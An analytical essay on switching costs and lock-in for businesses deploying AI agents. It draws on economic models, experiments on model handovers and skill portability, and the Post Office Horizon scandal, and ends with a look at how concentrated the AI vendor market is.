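Suppose a large retailer pays a vendor to run its refunds. A rival offers an equally good service for $0.8 million a year, at a price it guarantees for three years, and moving would cost $0.5 million once. Over three years, leaving would cost $2.9 million in total. The current vendor can therefore charge up to about $0.97 million a year before the retailer would save money by leaving:

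highest annual price = rival's annual price + (moving cost ÷ years)

If agents halve the moving cost, this ceiling falls to about $0.88 million. It also depends on how far ahead the retailer plans:

| Planning horizon | Ceiling if moving costs $0.5 million | Ceiling if moving costs $0.25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.30 million | $1.05 million |
| 3 years | $0.97 million | $0.88 million |
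| 5 years | $0.90 million | $0.85 million |

A retailer that expects to change vendors again within a year has to recover the whole moving cost in that year, so it will tolerate a much higher price. Over the whole period, though, the vendor can extract no more than the moving cost. In practice the limit may be higher, because a manager who fears a botched migration will pay extra to avoid one. The vendor can also exploit the moving cost by letting the service get worse instead of raising the price.

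Farrell and Klemperer call the resulting pattern bargains followed by rip-offs. In their simplest model, two vendors compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing vendors costs the customer s. In the second period, the customer's current vendor charges just under c₂ + s, since the rival cannot profitably go below c₂. Both vendors foresee this profit, so they compete for the customer by cutting the first-period price to c₁ − s. The customer pays c₁ + c₂ in total, the same as without switching costs. On this reasoning, the retailer would have received its half million in advance, as an introductory discount.

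Real markets seldom work so neatly, because vendors may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, and customers may distrust a low first price. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) models customers who respond less to early discounts because they know that a vendor with a large market share will charge more later. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) models a market in which new customers keep arriving and some old ones leave, and finds that switching costs raise both prices and profits. But *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs* (Rhodes, 2013) finds that they can raise or lower prices in the long run, and are more likely to raise them in the short run.

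Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. They also cite Greenstein's study of mainframe computers, perhaps the nearest historical parallel to AI platforms. Greenstein found that US federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy from the vendor they already had, even after controlling for other reasons that vendor might suit them.

Large customers may be more exposed than small ones, because a vendor can most easily charge existing customers more when it negotiates with each one separately. If a vendor has a single public price, raising that price drives away new customers, so the kitchen shop is partly protected by the vendor's need to attract them. In Farrell and Shapiro's *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988), the firm with attached customers typically concentrates on them and leaves new buyers to its rival, so switching costs encourage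 new firms to enter. Only about a fifth of US firms use AI, so vendors still have many new buyers to compete for, which probably holds prices down for now.

### When a new model takes over a half-finished job

Some work can be half done when the model changes. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing models mid-task, using 500 real software faults, each with tests that show whether a fix works. A cheap model started on a fault, and a stronger model from the same vendor took over partway through. In the standard handover, the stronger model received the edited files and the full history of what the cheap model had written, tried and read. In another version, it received only the task and the edited files.

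| | Claude: faults fixed | Claude: average cost | GPT: faults fixed | GPT: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model takes over with full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Strong model takes over with files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

With the full history, the stronger model recovered 47% of the quality gap for Claude and 36% for GPT, at four and six times the cost of the cheap model alone. Much of the extra cost came from the stronger model processing a long inherited history at each step. Without the history, it recovered 64% and 84%. For Claude, it would have been better to discard the work and restart with the stronger model, which cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and fixed 79.2% of the faults.

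In the other direction, histories helped. A weak Claude model that took over from a strong one recovered 50% of the gap with the history and 28% without it. The type of task also mattered. In a test of web research, a stronger GPT model that inherited a weaker one's full history recovered almost 96% of the gap, though it still cost more than restarting.

Ganz and colleagues tested handovers only between models from the same company, running in the same harness with the same tools, so nobody had to convert a memory format or rebuild a connector. A deployer can avoid most handovers of this kind by letting the old agent finish its open cases while its replacement takes new ones. The experiment is more useful as a warning against copying everything to the new agent. For example, the old agent's notes on a disputed refund may contain wrong guesses, and the new agent might do better with only the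 order record and the policy.

### Whether skills, instructions and memory carry over

Written skills transfer well between vendors. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) gave skills developed by Claude Opus 4.6 to six other models from five providers. Their success rates rose by about 35 to 44 percentage points, similar to Opus's own gain of 40.5. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 65.0% of tasks with Claude's skills and on 69.8% with skills it had developed itself. Skills can also transfer between harnesses. In *SkillOpt* (2026), nearly all the skills that researchers moved between models, harnesses or benchmarks gave better results than using no skill.

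Performance drops more when skills are moved to a weaker model. *SkillAdam* (2026) moved skills from GPT-5.5 to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which kept about 81% of the larger model's performance. Some of that loss is due to the smaller model's lower ability rather than a fault in the skills. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) likewise found that results depend on both the model that writes a skill and the model that uses it.

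Whether a skill transfers also depends on its content. *WikiSkill* (2026) found that general procedures transfer, while workarounds for one model can make another perform worse. Suppose the shop's old agent kept reading the day as the month, so a skill told it to swap the two. A new agent that reads dates correctly would get them wrong if it followed that skill.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests reducing this problem by building skills from the logs of several models. Those skills reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills built from one model's logs. A likely explanation is that a workaround for one model's quirk doesn't appear in the others' logs. Li's *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of 124 papers, classifies written skills as portable between models, and code as portable if both models can call the same software.

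Instructions optimised for one model transfer less dependably. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved such instructions among 11 models and found that most transfers had no effect or did harm, with an average change in accuracy of −1.4%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports better results, with 31 of 49 transfers improving play and 16 worsening it. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested shortened prompts and found that most transfers worked, but one prompt failed on all five other models. These overall results are of limited help to a deployer moving to one particular model, which has to test whether its own instructions still work there.

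Memory is harder to move than skills. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually build memory into one agent and one storage system. Moving it may therefore mean rewriting how an agent saves and recalls things, as well as converting the data. Companies can swap one relational database for another because these databases all accept the query language SQL, but agent memory has no shared language of this kind. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent learns from a failure never to copy a certain test configuration into the live system, and the lesson is lost when the developer switches tools. The problem is real, though Jayaram and colleagues have some interest in describing it this way, since they work at IBM and are developing a shared memory layer.

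A deployer that plans ahead can avoid losing an agent's memory and task records when it changes vendors. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) built an agent that stores its identity, memory and code separately from the model and harness. They moved it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude with its memory and task records intact. They stopped the old copy from taking work, saved and checked its state, connected the new services, loaded the memory, and tested the result before resuming. The old copy has to stay blocked because two active refund agents, for example, might each pay the same customer. Zhao and Zhao claim that the records and tasks carried over, but not that the agent behaved as before. A deployer whose agent's memory is stored on a vendor's platform can't do the same unless the platform, a contract or the law allows it to export that memory.

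### Whether agents weaken or strengthen lock-in

Many companies keep old business systems because replacing them is tedious. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that agents will remove this reason to stay. To change payroll systems, a company has to match data fields, rebuild connections, and run both systems until the new one is stable. Each task has a clear test of success, so agents can do it, and Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of switching to fall towards zero. The remaining lock-in would come from context the customer can't export, such as a history of interactions that trains a better model, and from other parties who refuse to move.

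Their theory also gives a reason to expect some costs to remain. As agents make work cheap, they argue, human checking becomes the scarce resource, and vendors will keep customers in areas where mistakes are very costly, such as tax filing. An agent might do nearly all the work of moving the shop's refunds, but someone would still have to decide whether the 60 changed decisions are improvements or errors, and cheap migration labour won't settle that if nobody understands the glassware exception.

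Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects dependence to shift from individual programs to the system that produces them. As agents write more of an organisation's software, the organisation may fit its tests, knowledge bases, working methods and staff skills to one vendor's models. It could then replace any single program easily but struggle to replace the system. Schieferdecker calls this software production lock-in.

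Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, agrees that companies that build software with AI exchange dependence on an application for dependence on AI infrastructure. Klotz considers the new dependence generally less binding, because several vendors offer comparable models and a company that changes vendor keeps its code. Klotz also notes that software companies are adding AI assistants and personalisation to their products, which makes those products harder to leave.

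These arguments are theoretical, and none of the three papers measures the cost of a real migration. Klotz's argument is persuasive when an agent's output is a program. If an agent writes refund software for the shop, the software keeps running after the shop drops the vendor, whereas an agent that decides each refund itself stops working when the shop loses access to it. A deployer can limit its dependence by having agents turn settled rules, such as the $500 approval limit, into ordinary code and using a model only for cases that need judgement.

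Agents probably make it cheaper to move any given process to another vendor, as Catalini and colleagues argue. But agents also encourage organisations to automate more, which leaves more to move. If a retailer goes from one automated process to four, and each costs half as much to move as the first once did, its total cost of leaving doubles. The retailer may then also check its vendor less closely, because it could do little about any problems it found.

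### Shared protocols and second vendors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, gives agents a common way to call tools. Without it, a shop with six tools and two agent vendors might need twelve connectors. If both vendors support MCP, the shop needs only six, and a third vendor that supports it adds none. Connecting a new vendor's agent to the shop's tools therefore takes much less work. But MCP doesn't specify when an agent should approve a refund, and the shop still has to decide what a new agent may do with each tool.

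A common format can help with skills in the same way. Li describes a convention called SKILL.md, in which a skill is a folder built around a text file that people can read and edit. Memory needs more than a shared way to send requests. Jayaram and colleagues want agents to have common operations for saving, recalling and merging memories, and rules for when two memories conflict.

A deployer can also pay part of the switching cost in advance by running two vendors at once. Suppose the large retailer sends 10% of its refunds to the rival to keep a second set of connectors, permissions and tests working. If this cuts the cost of a full move from $0.5 million to $0.1 million, the main vendor's three-year ceiling falls from about $0.97 million to $0.83 million. The retailer could therefore save up to $0.13 million a year on price, and it would have a fallback during an outage. But it would also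 have to maintain two sets of instructions and learn what mistakes each agent makes.

Work can still be hard to move when an organisation uses several vendors. Jayaram and colleagues describe developers who use several coding agents on the same project, while their preferences and lessons remain in each tool's own files. To avoid this, the retailer would need to keep its refund rules and case notes in a data store that both agents can read.

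Two contracts may also offer less protection than expected if both platforms run on the same developer's model, because one model retirement, outage or price rise can affect both. The retailer therefore needs to know which model each platform uses.

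## Why a locked-in customer checks less

Suppose the kitchen shop finds out that its refund agent has been paying fraudulent claims. It can use the evidence to demand compensation, and threaten to leave if the vendor refuses. But if the vendor knows that the shop can't easily leave, it has little reason to pay. The evidence is then worth less to the shop, so the shop has less reason to look for it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this problem mathematically. It uses the term "proxy compliance" for cases where a vendor meets the visible requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

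### The players and the order of moves

The model has two players, a vendor and a deployer, and a regulator whose rules both of them know in advance. The vendor moves first. It chooses how auditable to make its product and how much to do to prevent harm, which Burnat and Davidson call mitigation. The deployer sees both choices, then decides whether to adopt the product and, if so, how closely to monitor it. Adopting it creates a switching cost. If harm then occurs and enough evidence comes to light, the regulator penalises the vendor.

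For the shop, the harm might be a wave of fraudulent refunds. Mitigation is the vendor's work to make the agent harder to fool, and monitoring is the shop's checking of the refunds it has paid.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | Auditability that the vendor builds in, from 0 to 1 |
| t₀ | Minimum auditability that a buyer or certifier requires |
| e | Mitigation by the vendor |
| m | Monitoring by the deployer |
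| s | Switching cost |
| θ | Probability of harm if the vendor does nothing to prevent it |
| q | Probability of harm after mitigation |
| p | Probability that the vendor's records and the deployer's monitoring produce usable evidence |
| Δ | Extra exposure from independent audits, which neither player controls |
| λF | Size of the penalty when there is evidence |
| κ | How much the deployer loses if harm happens |
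| δ | Share of that loss the deployer could recover with evidence if switching were free |

The general version also has coefficients for the cost of each activity and for how much it helps detection. With these set to 1, as in Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the two probabilities are:

q = θ − e (or zero, if e is larger than θ)

p = 1 − exp(−t − m)

More auditability or more monitoring makes evidence likelier, but each extra bit helps less than the one before. The share of its loss that the deployer can actually recover, r, shrinks as the switching cost grows:

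r = δ ÷ (1 + s)

If δ is 1, a deployer with a switching cost of 1 can recover half its loss when it has evidence, and a deployer with a switching cost of 9 can recover a tenth. Once the deployer has adopted the product, the payoffs are:

vendor's payoff = B − t²/2 − e²/2 − λF × q × (p + Δ)

deployer's payoff = V − I − m²/2 − κ × q × (1 − r × p)

B is what the vendor earns from the sale, V is what the product is worth to the deployer, and I is the cost of installing it. The squared terms are the costs of auditability, mitigation and monitoring, so doing twice as much of any of them costs four times as much. The last term in each line is the expected loss from harm. The vendor loses only if evidence exists, while the deployer loses whenever harm happens but recovers part of the loss if it has evidence.

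### From a high switching cost to more harm

The last decision comes first in the solution, because the vendor chooses with the deployer's reaction in mind. The deployer keeps adding monitoring until the next bit costs as much as it brings in:

m = κ × q × r × exp(−t − m)

The left side is the cost of slightly more monitoring. The right side is the loss at stake, times the share r that the deployer can recover, times the probability that the deployer still has no evidence. A higher switching cost lowers r, so the deployer monitors less. If it could never switch vendors, r would be close to zero and it would hardly monitor at all.

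The vendor sets auditability t at exactly t₀, the lowest level at which the deployer will adopt the product. Going further would cost the vendor money and produce more evidence against it. A deployer with better records monitors less, which partly offsets the extra evidence, but Burnat and Davidson show that the offset is never large enough to cancel it.

This depends on nobody paying extra for auditability above the minimum. The high transparency scores of vendors that sell mainly to businesses suggest that some real buyers may well do so.

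The vendor adds mitigation until the next bit costs as much as it saves in expected penalties:

e = λF × [p + Δ + (1 − p) × m/(1 + m)]

Most of the saving is direct, since harm that doesn't happen can't lead to a penalty. The final term is an indirect gain that arises because the deployer monitors a safer product less, so the remaining harm is less likely to be discovered. Both p and the final term fall when monitoring falls. A high switching cost therefore reduces monitoring, evidence, expected penalties and mitigation, while the vendor's paperwork stays the same.

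### The worked example

Burnat and Davidson set the probability of harm without mitigation at 0.6, the required auditability at 0.2, and κ, δ and λF at 1. Society loses 1 for each unit of harm, so the best level of mitigation for society is 0.6, which prevents all harm.

| | s | Δ | Monitoring | Probability of evidence | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
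| Low switching cost, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Low switching cost, strong independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0 |

Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 more than triples monitoring and reduces expected harm by about 27%. Even with a switching cost of zero, the same equations give expected harm of about 0.21, because a deployer that can leave freely still has to pay for monitoring and catches only some problems.

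Independent audits can remove the harm completely, and the third row uses more auditing than this requires. When no harm is left, the deployer has nothing to look for and stops monitoring. The vendor's required records then produce evidence with a probability of 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18, so audits have to add about 0.42 to raise the vendor's mitigation to 0.6. Because the switching cost matters only through monitoring, this audit exposure is enough however locked in the deployer is.

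In theory, buyers could also prevent all harm by raising the minimum auditability they require from 0.2 to about 0.92, because the vendor's own records would then create enough exposure. This assumes that the required records reveal harm, but a vendor that writes its own documentation can satisfy a longer checklist without making problems easier to find.

Burnat and Davidson also consider mandatory incident reports and liability for harm itself. Both add directly to the vendor's expected penalty and so increase mitigation. Liability has the advantage that, in the model, the vendor can't weaken it by keeping poor records, although in a real court somebody still has to prove what happened.

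### How far to trust the model

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured s for a real deployer, so the 27% doesn't measure how much the kitchen shop would benefit from easier switching. Δ is an index of exposure rather than a probability. The model also leaves out what audits cost, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to spend money on audits or on making switching easier.

The model also has only one vendor and one period. Competition would affect the switching cost, and a vendor that expects to sell again next year has a reputation to protect. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge both points and add that repeated dealings could turn compliance for show into a habit.

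A less obvious weakness of the example is its assumption that the deployer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done. Real customers mostly can't, because vendors publish so little about the safety of their agents. If the deployer can't see mitigation, the vendor no longer gains indirectly from reassuring the deployer. Reworking the example with hidden mitigation gives expected harm of 0.39 with the high switching cost and 0.33 with the low one, so easier switching reduces harm by less than in the original example. The audit threshold stays at 0.42.

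The result about audits holds only if the audits are genuine. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they audit can share an interest in looking rigorous. An audit adds little to Δ if the vendor picks the data and can block publication.

Nobody has tested the model on AI vendors. In the Bank of England survey, financial firms rely on vendors' safety assurances, which fits the model, but firms without the staff to run their own checks would also rely on those assurances. Burnat and Davidson suggest studying how monitoring changes when companies switch providers or when regulators gain new access. They warn that riskier industries may also have stricter rules, which would confound the comparison.

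### Horizon and its record of keystrokes

The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, is a well-documented case from before AI agents. Fujitsu ran it under a contract dated July 1999, and it reached all Post Office branches around 2000. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, entered every sale, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

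Bugs had caused some of these shortfalls. When 555 subpostmasters sued, the judge examined the system in detail (Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*). The two sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts, though the subpostmasters' expert later lowered the top figure to 21. Fraser concluded that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The version in use by 2019 was much better.

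In terms of the model, Fujitsu was the vendor and the Post Office was the deployer. They and the subpostmasters had very different views of the same transactions:

| | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Subpostmaster | Reports and logs for one branch, for 42 days at first and later 60 | What happened to the data after it left the branch |
| Post Office | Branch data and its own management reports | The record of keystrokes, unless it asked Fujitsu |
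| Fujitsu | All transaction data, the keystroke record and its own files on known errors | Much of what its own staff had done with their most powerful access rights, because it kept poor logs of this until about 2017 |

Horizon could, in principle, be audited. Fujitsu kept a protected store of audit data, including every key pressed at a branch counter, designed so that entries could be read but never rewritten. The store had some gaps and duplicates, but Fraser still considered it the best evidence available. The Post Office decided how to handle discrepancies without consulting the full data. It relied instead on management reports that didn't record every keystroke and were sometimes wrong.

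In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a £76.09 phone bill. According to the management data, the subpostmaster then reversed the payment, and the Post Office charged the branch for it. The subpostmaster denied reversing it and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. As Fraser pointed out, a less persistent subpostmaster would have paid, and the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't owed.

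Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each audit request above a yearly allowance. Some Post Office documents suggest that the charges discouraged staff from making requests, which is the judgment's closest match to the mechanism in Burnat and Davidson's model. But the price can't explain much. The Post Office has paid lawyers about £300 million since 2014, according to Computer Weekly, which would have covered 300,000 audit requests even at £1,000 each.

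In many years the Post Office made more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts, and even the subpostmasters' expert accepted that it couldn't reasonably have checked the audit store for each one. But Fraser could see no good reason for failing to consult the data when a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall, and even less reason when the Post Office was prosecuting.

### What Fujitsu and the Post Office concealed

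Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts from outside the branch, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Fujitsu tried to keep the extent of these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and Fraser thought it might not have told the Post Office everything either. The Post Office had therefore made misleading public statements. The extent of the powers was revealed largely by Roll, a witness who had worked on Horizon for Fujitsu in the system's early years.

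Fujitsu also knew about bugs long before it admitted them. In February 2006, one of its engineers wrote that a fault "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found that people at Fujitsu had discussed whether to tell the Post Office about certain problems. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu to find out whether a bug had caused a shortfall, so it could not easily tell when Fujitsu was withholding information.

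This part of the case fits the model well. Fujitsu, the vendor, supplied the record its contract required, kept control of the evidence that could have been used against it, and left known faults in place for years. The fit isn't perfect, because Fujitsu did fix bugs as they came up, and experts for both sides credited those fixes with part of the later improvement.

The Post Office also concealed information. In July 2016 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on a blogger's claims about Horizon. A senior manager ordered an urgent review, then told staff the same day to "stand down". The reason is blacked out in the documents the court saw, and no witness explained it. That month, the Post Office's board approved a strategy paper that described its IT as "not fit for purpose", while its solicitors told the subpostmasters that human error or dishonesty was the most likely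 cause of the shortfalls.

Jones (2025), in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*, quotes the later public inquiry's finding that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The inquiry has yet to report on who was to blame, including Fujitsu's share. Five of its volumes were still unpublished in July 2026, according to BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal*.

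### How courts treated the computer's figures

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, just as Horizon was reaching the branches. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless somebody produced evidence that it hadn't.

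The presumption that computers work correctly makes sense for most records, because otherwise a defendant could delay any trial by demanding proof that even a simple machine like a till was working. But it puts the burden on the defendant, and in these cases the defendant had a few weeks of branch logs, while Fujitsu had the audit store and the error files. In Burnat and Davidson's model, missing evidence lets the vendor escape a penalty, and in the Horizon cases it also led to defendants being punished.

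According to inquiry figures reported in City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 of them were convicted, which implies roughly 940 to 950 convictions. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* gives a round figure of 1,000 convictions between 1999 and 2015. It also reports that the inquiry's chair saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

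In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned most of the rest.

### What finally produced independent evidence

Journalists and consultants had found problems with Horizon years earlier. According to a timeline in Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract*, Computer Weekly published its first investigation in 2009, and a 2014 review by the accountancy firm Deloitte found that branch data could be altered remotely. The timeline also lists a further review in 2016 that the Post Office shut down. The reviewers were outsiders, but their client could stop the work or withhold the results. The Horizon case shows that auditors must be independent of the deployer as well as the vendor.

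The lawsuit broke the deadlock because a court could order both companies to hand over documents. The most useful evidence was Fujitsu's own incident reports and error files, and the subpostmasters' expert and his team went through many thousands of them. Even then, Fujitsu produced about 5,000 more error files in September 2019, months after the trial had ended. The Post Office fought hard throughout and at one point asked Fraser to step down from the case. A public inquiry followed in 2020, and from June 2021 it could compel witnesses and documents (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

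The lawsuit and inquiry correspond to Δ in the model, but they came almost twenty years late. Audits work in the model because the vendor knows about them before it decides how much harm to prevent. A trial the vendor didn't expect can establish the truth and get people compensated, but it can't change what the vendor did in 2001.

Fujitsu's penalty was also small for a long time. In January 2024 its executive Paul Patterson admitted to MPs that Horizon had bugs and that Fujitsu had helped with the prosecutions, and he accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute to compensation (The Daily Telegraph, 2024). MPs have since urged the company to make an interim payment immediately (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). By October 2026, total compensation had passed £1.7 billion (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*). In the model, the effect of evidence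 on the vendor is multiplied by λF, so even perfect evidence won't make a vendor more careful if it expects no penalty.

### Why replacing Horizon took so long

The Post Office was locked in. Minutes of an executive meeting in January 2017 record that negotiations would be tough because the Post Office did "not hold the power" and Fujitsu saw the contract as a "cash cow". If Fujitsu refused to cooperate, the Post Office's only choice was to start building an alternative. These minutes are good evidence because the executives weren't writing for the public.

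Four years later, the Post Office had to amend the contract to include a process for getting access to Fujitsu's intellectual property, so that it could eventually leave. At the same time, it extended the contract to March 2024, with an option for another year. It was also building its own replacement, but Stotles reports that it scrapped that project in 2024. It then extended the contract from April 2025 to March 2026, and again to March 2027 for £41 million.

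The Post Office's latest extension notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), concludes that it "would not be possible to simply hand this system over to another supplier". Horizon combines five systems in one, covering banking, government services, post and more. It uses versions of software languages that are now out of date, and its design makes it hard to change one part at a time. Moving to another supplier would also mean transferring data and know-how and paying for two systems at once.

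The Post Office had a reason to put this strongly, because procurement law allowed it to extend the contract without a new competition only if changing supplier would cause serious technical or economic problems. The notice also gives the contract's total value as £2.48 billion, nearly three times the original £847 million. The total covers more than 25 years, inflation and many added services, so it doesn't show that Fujitsu overcharged.

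A vendor that wants to leave can be as much of a problem for a locked-in customer as one that raises its prices. When the Post Office asked Fujitsu to continue for up to five more years, at a cost of up to £180 million, Fujitsu said it would do so only if convinced that the Post Office had a workable plan to replace Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. By then, the scandal had made the contract an embarrassment.

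In 2026 the Post Office hired the consultancy Accenture to take over running Horizon while other companies help to build its successor. The Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* says the handover involves moving "knowledge, ways of working and key people" from Fujitsu. So even with the code and the contract rights, the new supplier needs some of the people who understand the system. Escher, one of the companies working on the successor, also supplied a component of the original Horizon. The new system will arrive in phases, and the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* says detailed timelines are still being worked out.

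### A customer that didn't want the evidence

Lock-in to Fujitsu is, on its own, a poor explanation of why the Post Office failed to check Horizon. In Burnat and Davidson's model, evidence can only help the deployer, because it lets the deployer recover some of its loss. But proof that Horizon made errors would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions and exposed the Post Office to huge claims. The Post Office told the court that the litigation was "an existential threat" to its business. A customer in that position may avoid evidence even if it is free to change supplier, and the model does not include this motive.

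The losses from Horizon's errors also fell mainly on subpostmasters, who had to make up the shortfalls. In the model, κ is therefore close to zero. The formula for monitoring multiplies κ by r, so a deployer that bears none of the harm monitors as little as one that can never leave. The Post Office was locked in and bore little of the harm, so the case can't show which contributed more to its failure to check.

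The Post Office did act when errors cost it money. Branches sold lottery tickets through a separate terminal, and staff had to copy the sales into Horizon by hand. The resulting corrections came to £22.8 million in 2007. They had already fallen to £4.5 million by 2011, and dropped below £1 million in 2012, when the Post Office introduced an automatic data feed. An internal document listed the cost of processing queries as a reason for the change.

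The kitchen shop has a similar mix of incentives. It has good reason to check whether its agent is paying fraudulent claims, because it loses money on them. When the agent refuses valid claims, the customers lose money and the shop saves it, at least until they start shopping elsewhere. Making it easier to change vendors would probably improve the shop's checks on overpayments, but do little for a customer who was refused a refund for a kettle that arrived cracked. That customer needs a way to see the record without the vendor or the shop being able to block it.

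## Whether the supply of AI models is concentrating

The kitchen shop's bargaining position depends on what it costs to leave a vendor and how many other vendors it could switch to. If ten companies offer an agent that handles refunds equally well, some of them will help pay for the move to win the shop's business. If only two or three do, they may all charge about the same.

### Chips, cloud and agent platforms

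The lower layers of the AI stack, chips and cloud computing, are the most concentrated. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the market for models is competitive, but they accept that these lower markets look substantially more concentrated. They say Nvidia had a near-monopoly in AI chips, which Google, AMD and Intel are now trying to break.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), nearly all AI deployments depend on such infrastructure companies for computing, storage or networks. This is consistent with the Bank of England survey, in which three providers accounted for 79% of such relationships.

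Agent platforms, at the top of the stack, are much less settled. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, in which 85% used at least two tools for running agents. Of these companies, 70% used Microsoft's platform, 68% OpenAI's and 47% Anthropic's, while 22% also ran their own software. About two thirds planned to change platforms within a year. Even a random sample of this size could be wrong by nine percentage points, and some companies that plan to switch may not follow through. But the three most common platforms belong to companies that also develop models, so a customer that changes platform may end up with one of the same few suppliers.

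### Who businesses pay for models

Many widely quoted market shares come from investors. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic receives 40% of what companies spend on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21% (cited in Bowling, 2026, *Anthropic Hits 40% of Enterprise AI Spend*). A survey by a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. The two firms surveyed different companies and may have counted different products, so neither ranking is reliable on its own.

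Payment records are better evidence. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses, publishes the share of its US customers that pay each AI vendor. In October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). A year earlier, 14.3% paid Anthropic and 35.8% paid OpenAI (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic took the lead in April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026).

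These figures have weaknesses too. Ramp's customers are unusually likely to adopt AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses the Ramp series to report that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, whereas the Census Bureau found that about a fifth of US firms used it. The Decoder points out that Ramp's index records which vendors a company pays but not how much. This matters because 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The index probably also understates how many businesses use Google's and Microsoft's AI, since a company that gets an AI assistant with its office software may never pay for it separately.

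### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so a market split 70–10–10–10 scores 5,200 and one split equally among four companies scores 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

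Menlo's 2025 estimate gives the three largest companies shares of 40%, 27% and 21%, which add 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The remaining 12% adds almost nothing if many tiny companies share it, and 144 if one company has it all. The index is therefore between 2,770 and 2,914, which means the market is about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal companies.

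| Source and measure | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, end of 2023 | OpenAI 50%, Anthropic 12%, Google 7% | 2,693 to 3,654 |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025, usage | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% | 2,131 to 2,300 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2025, spending | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| a16z, spending | OpenAI 56% | At least 3,136 |
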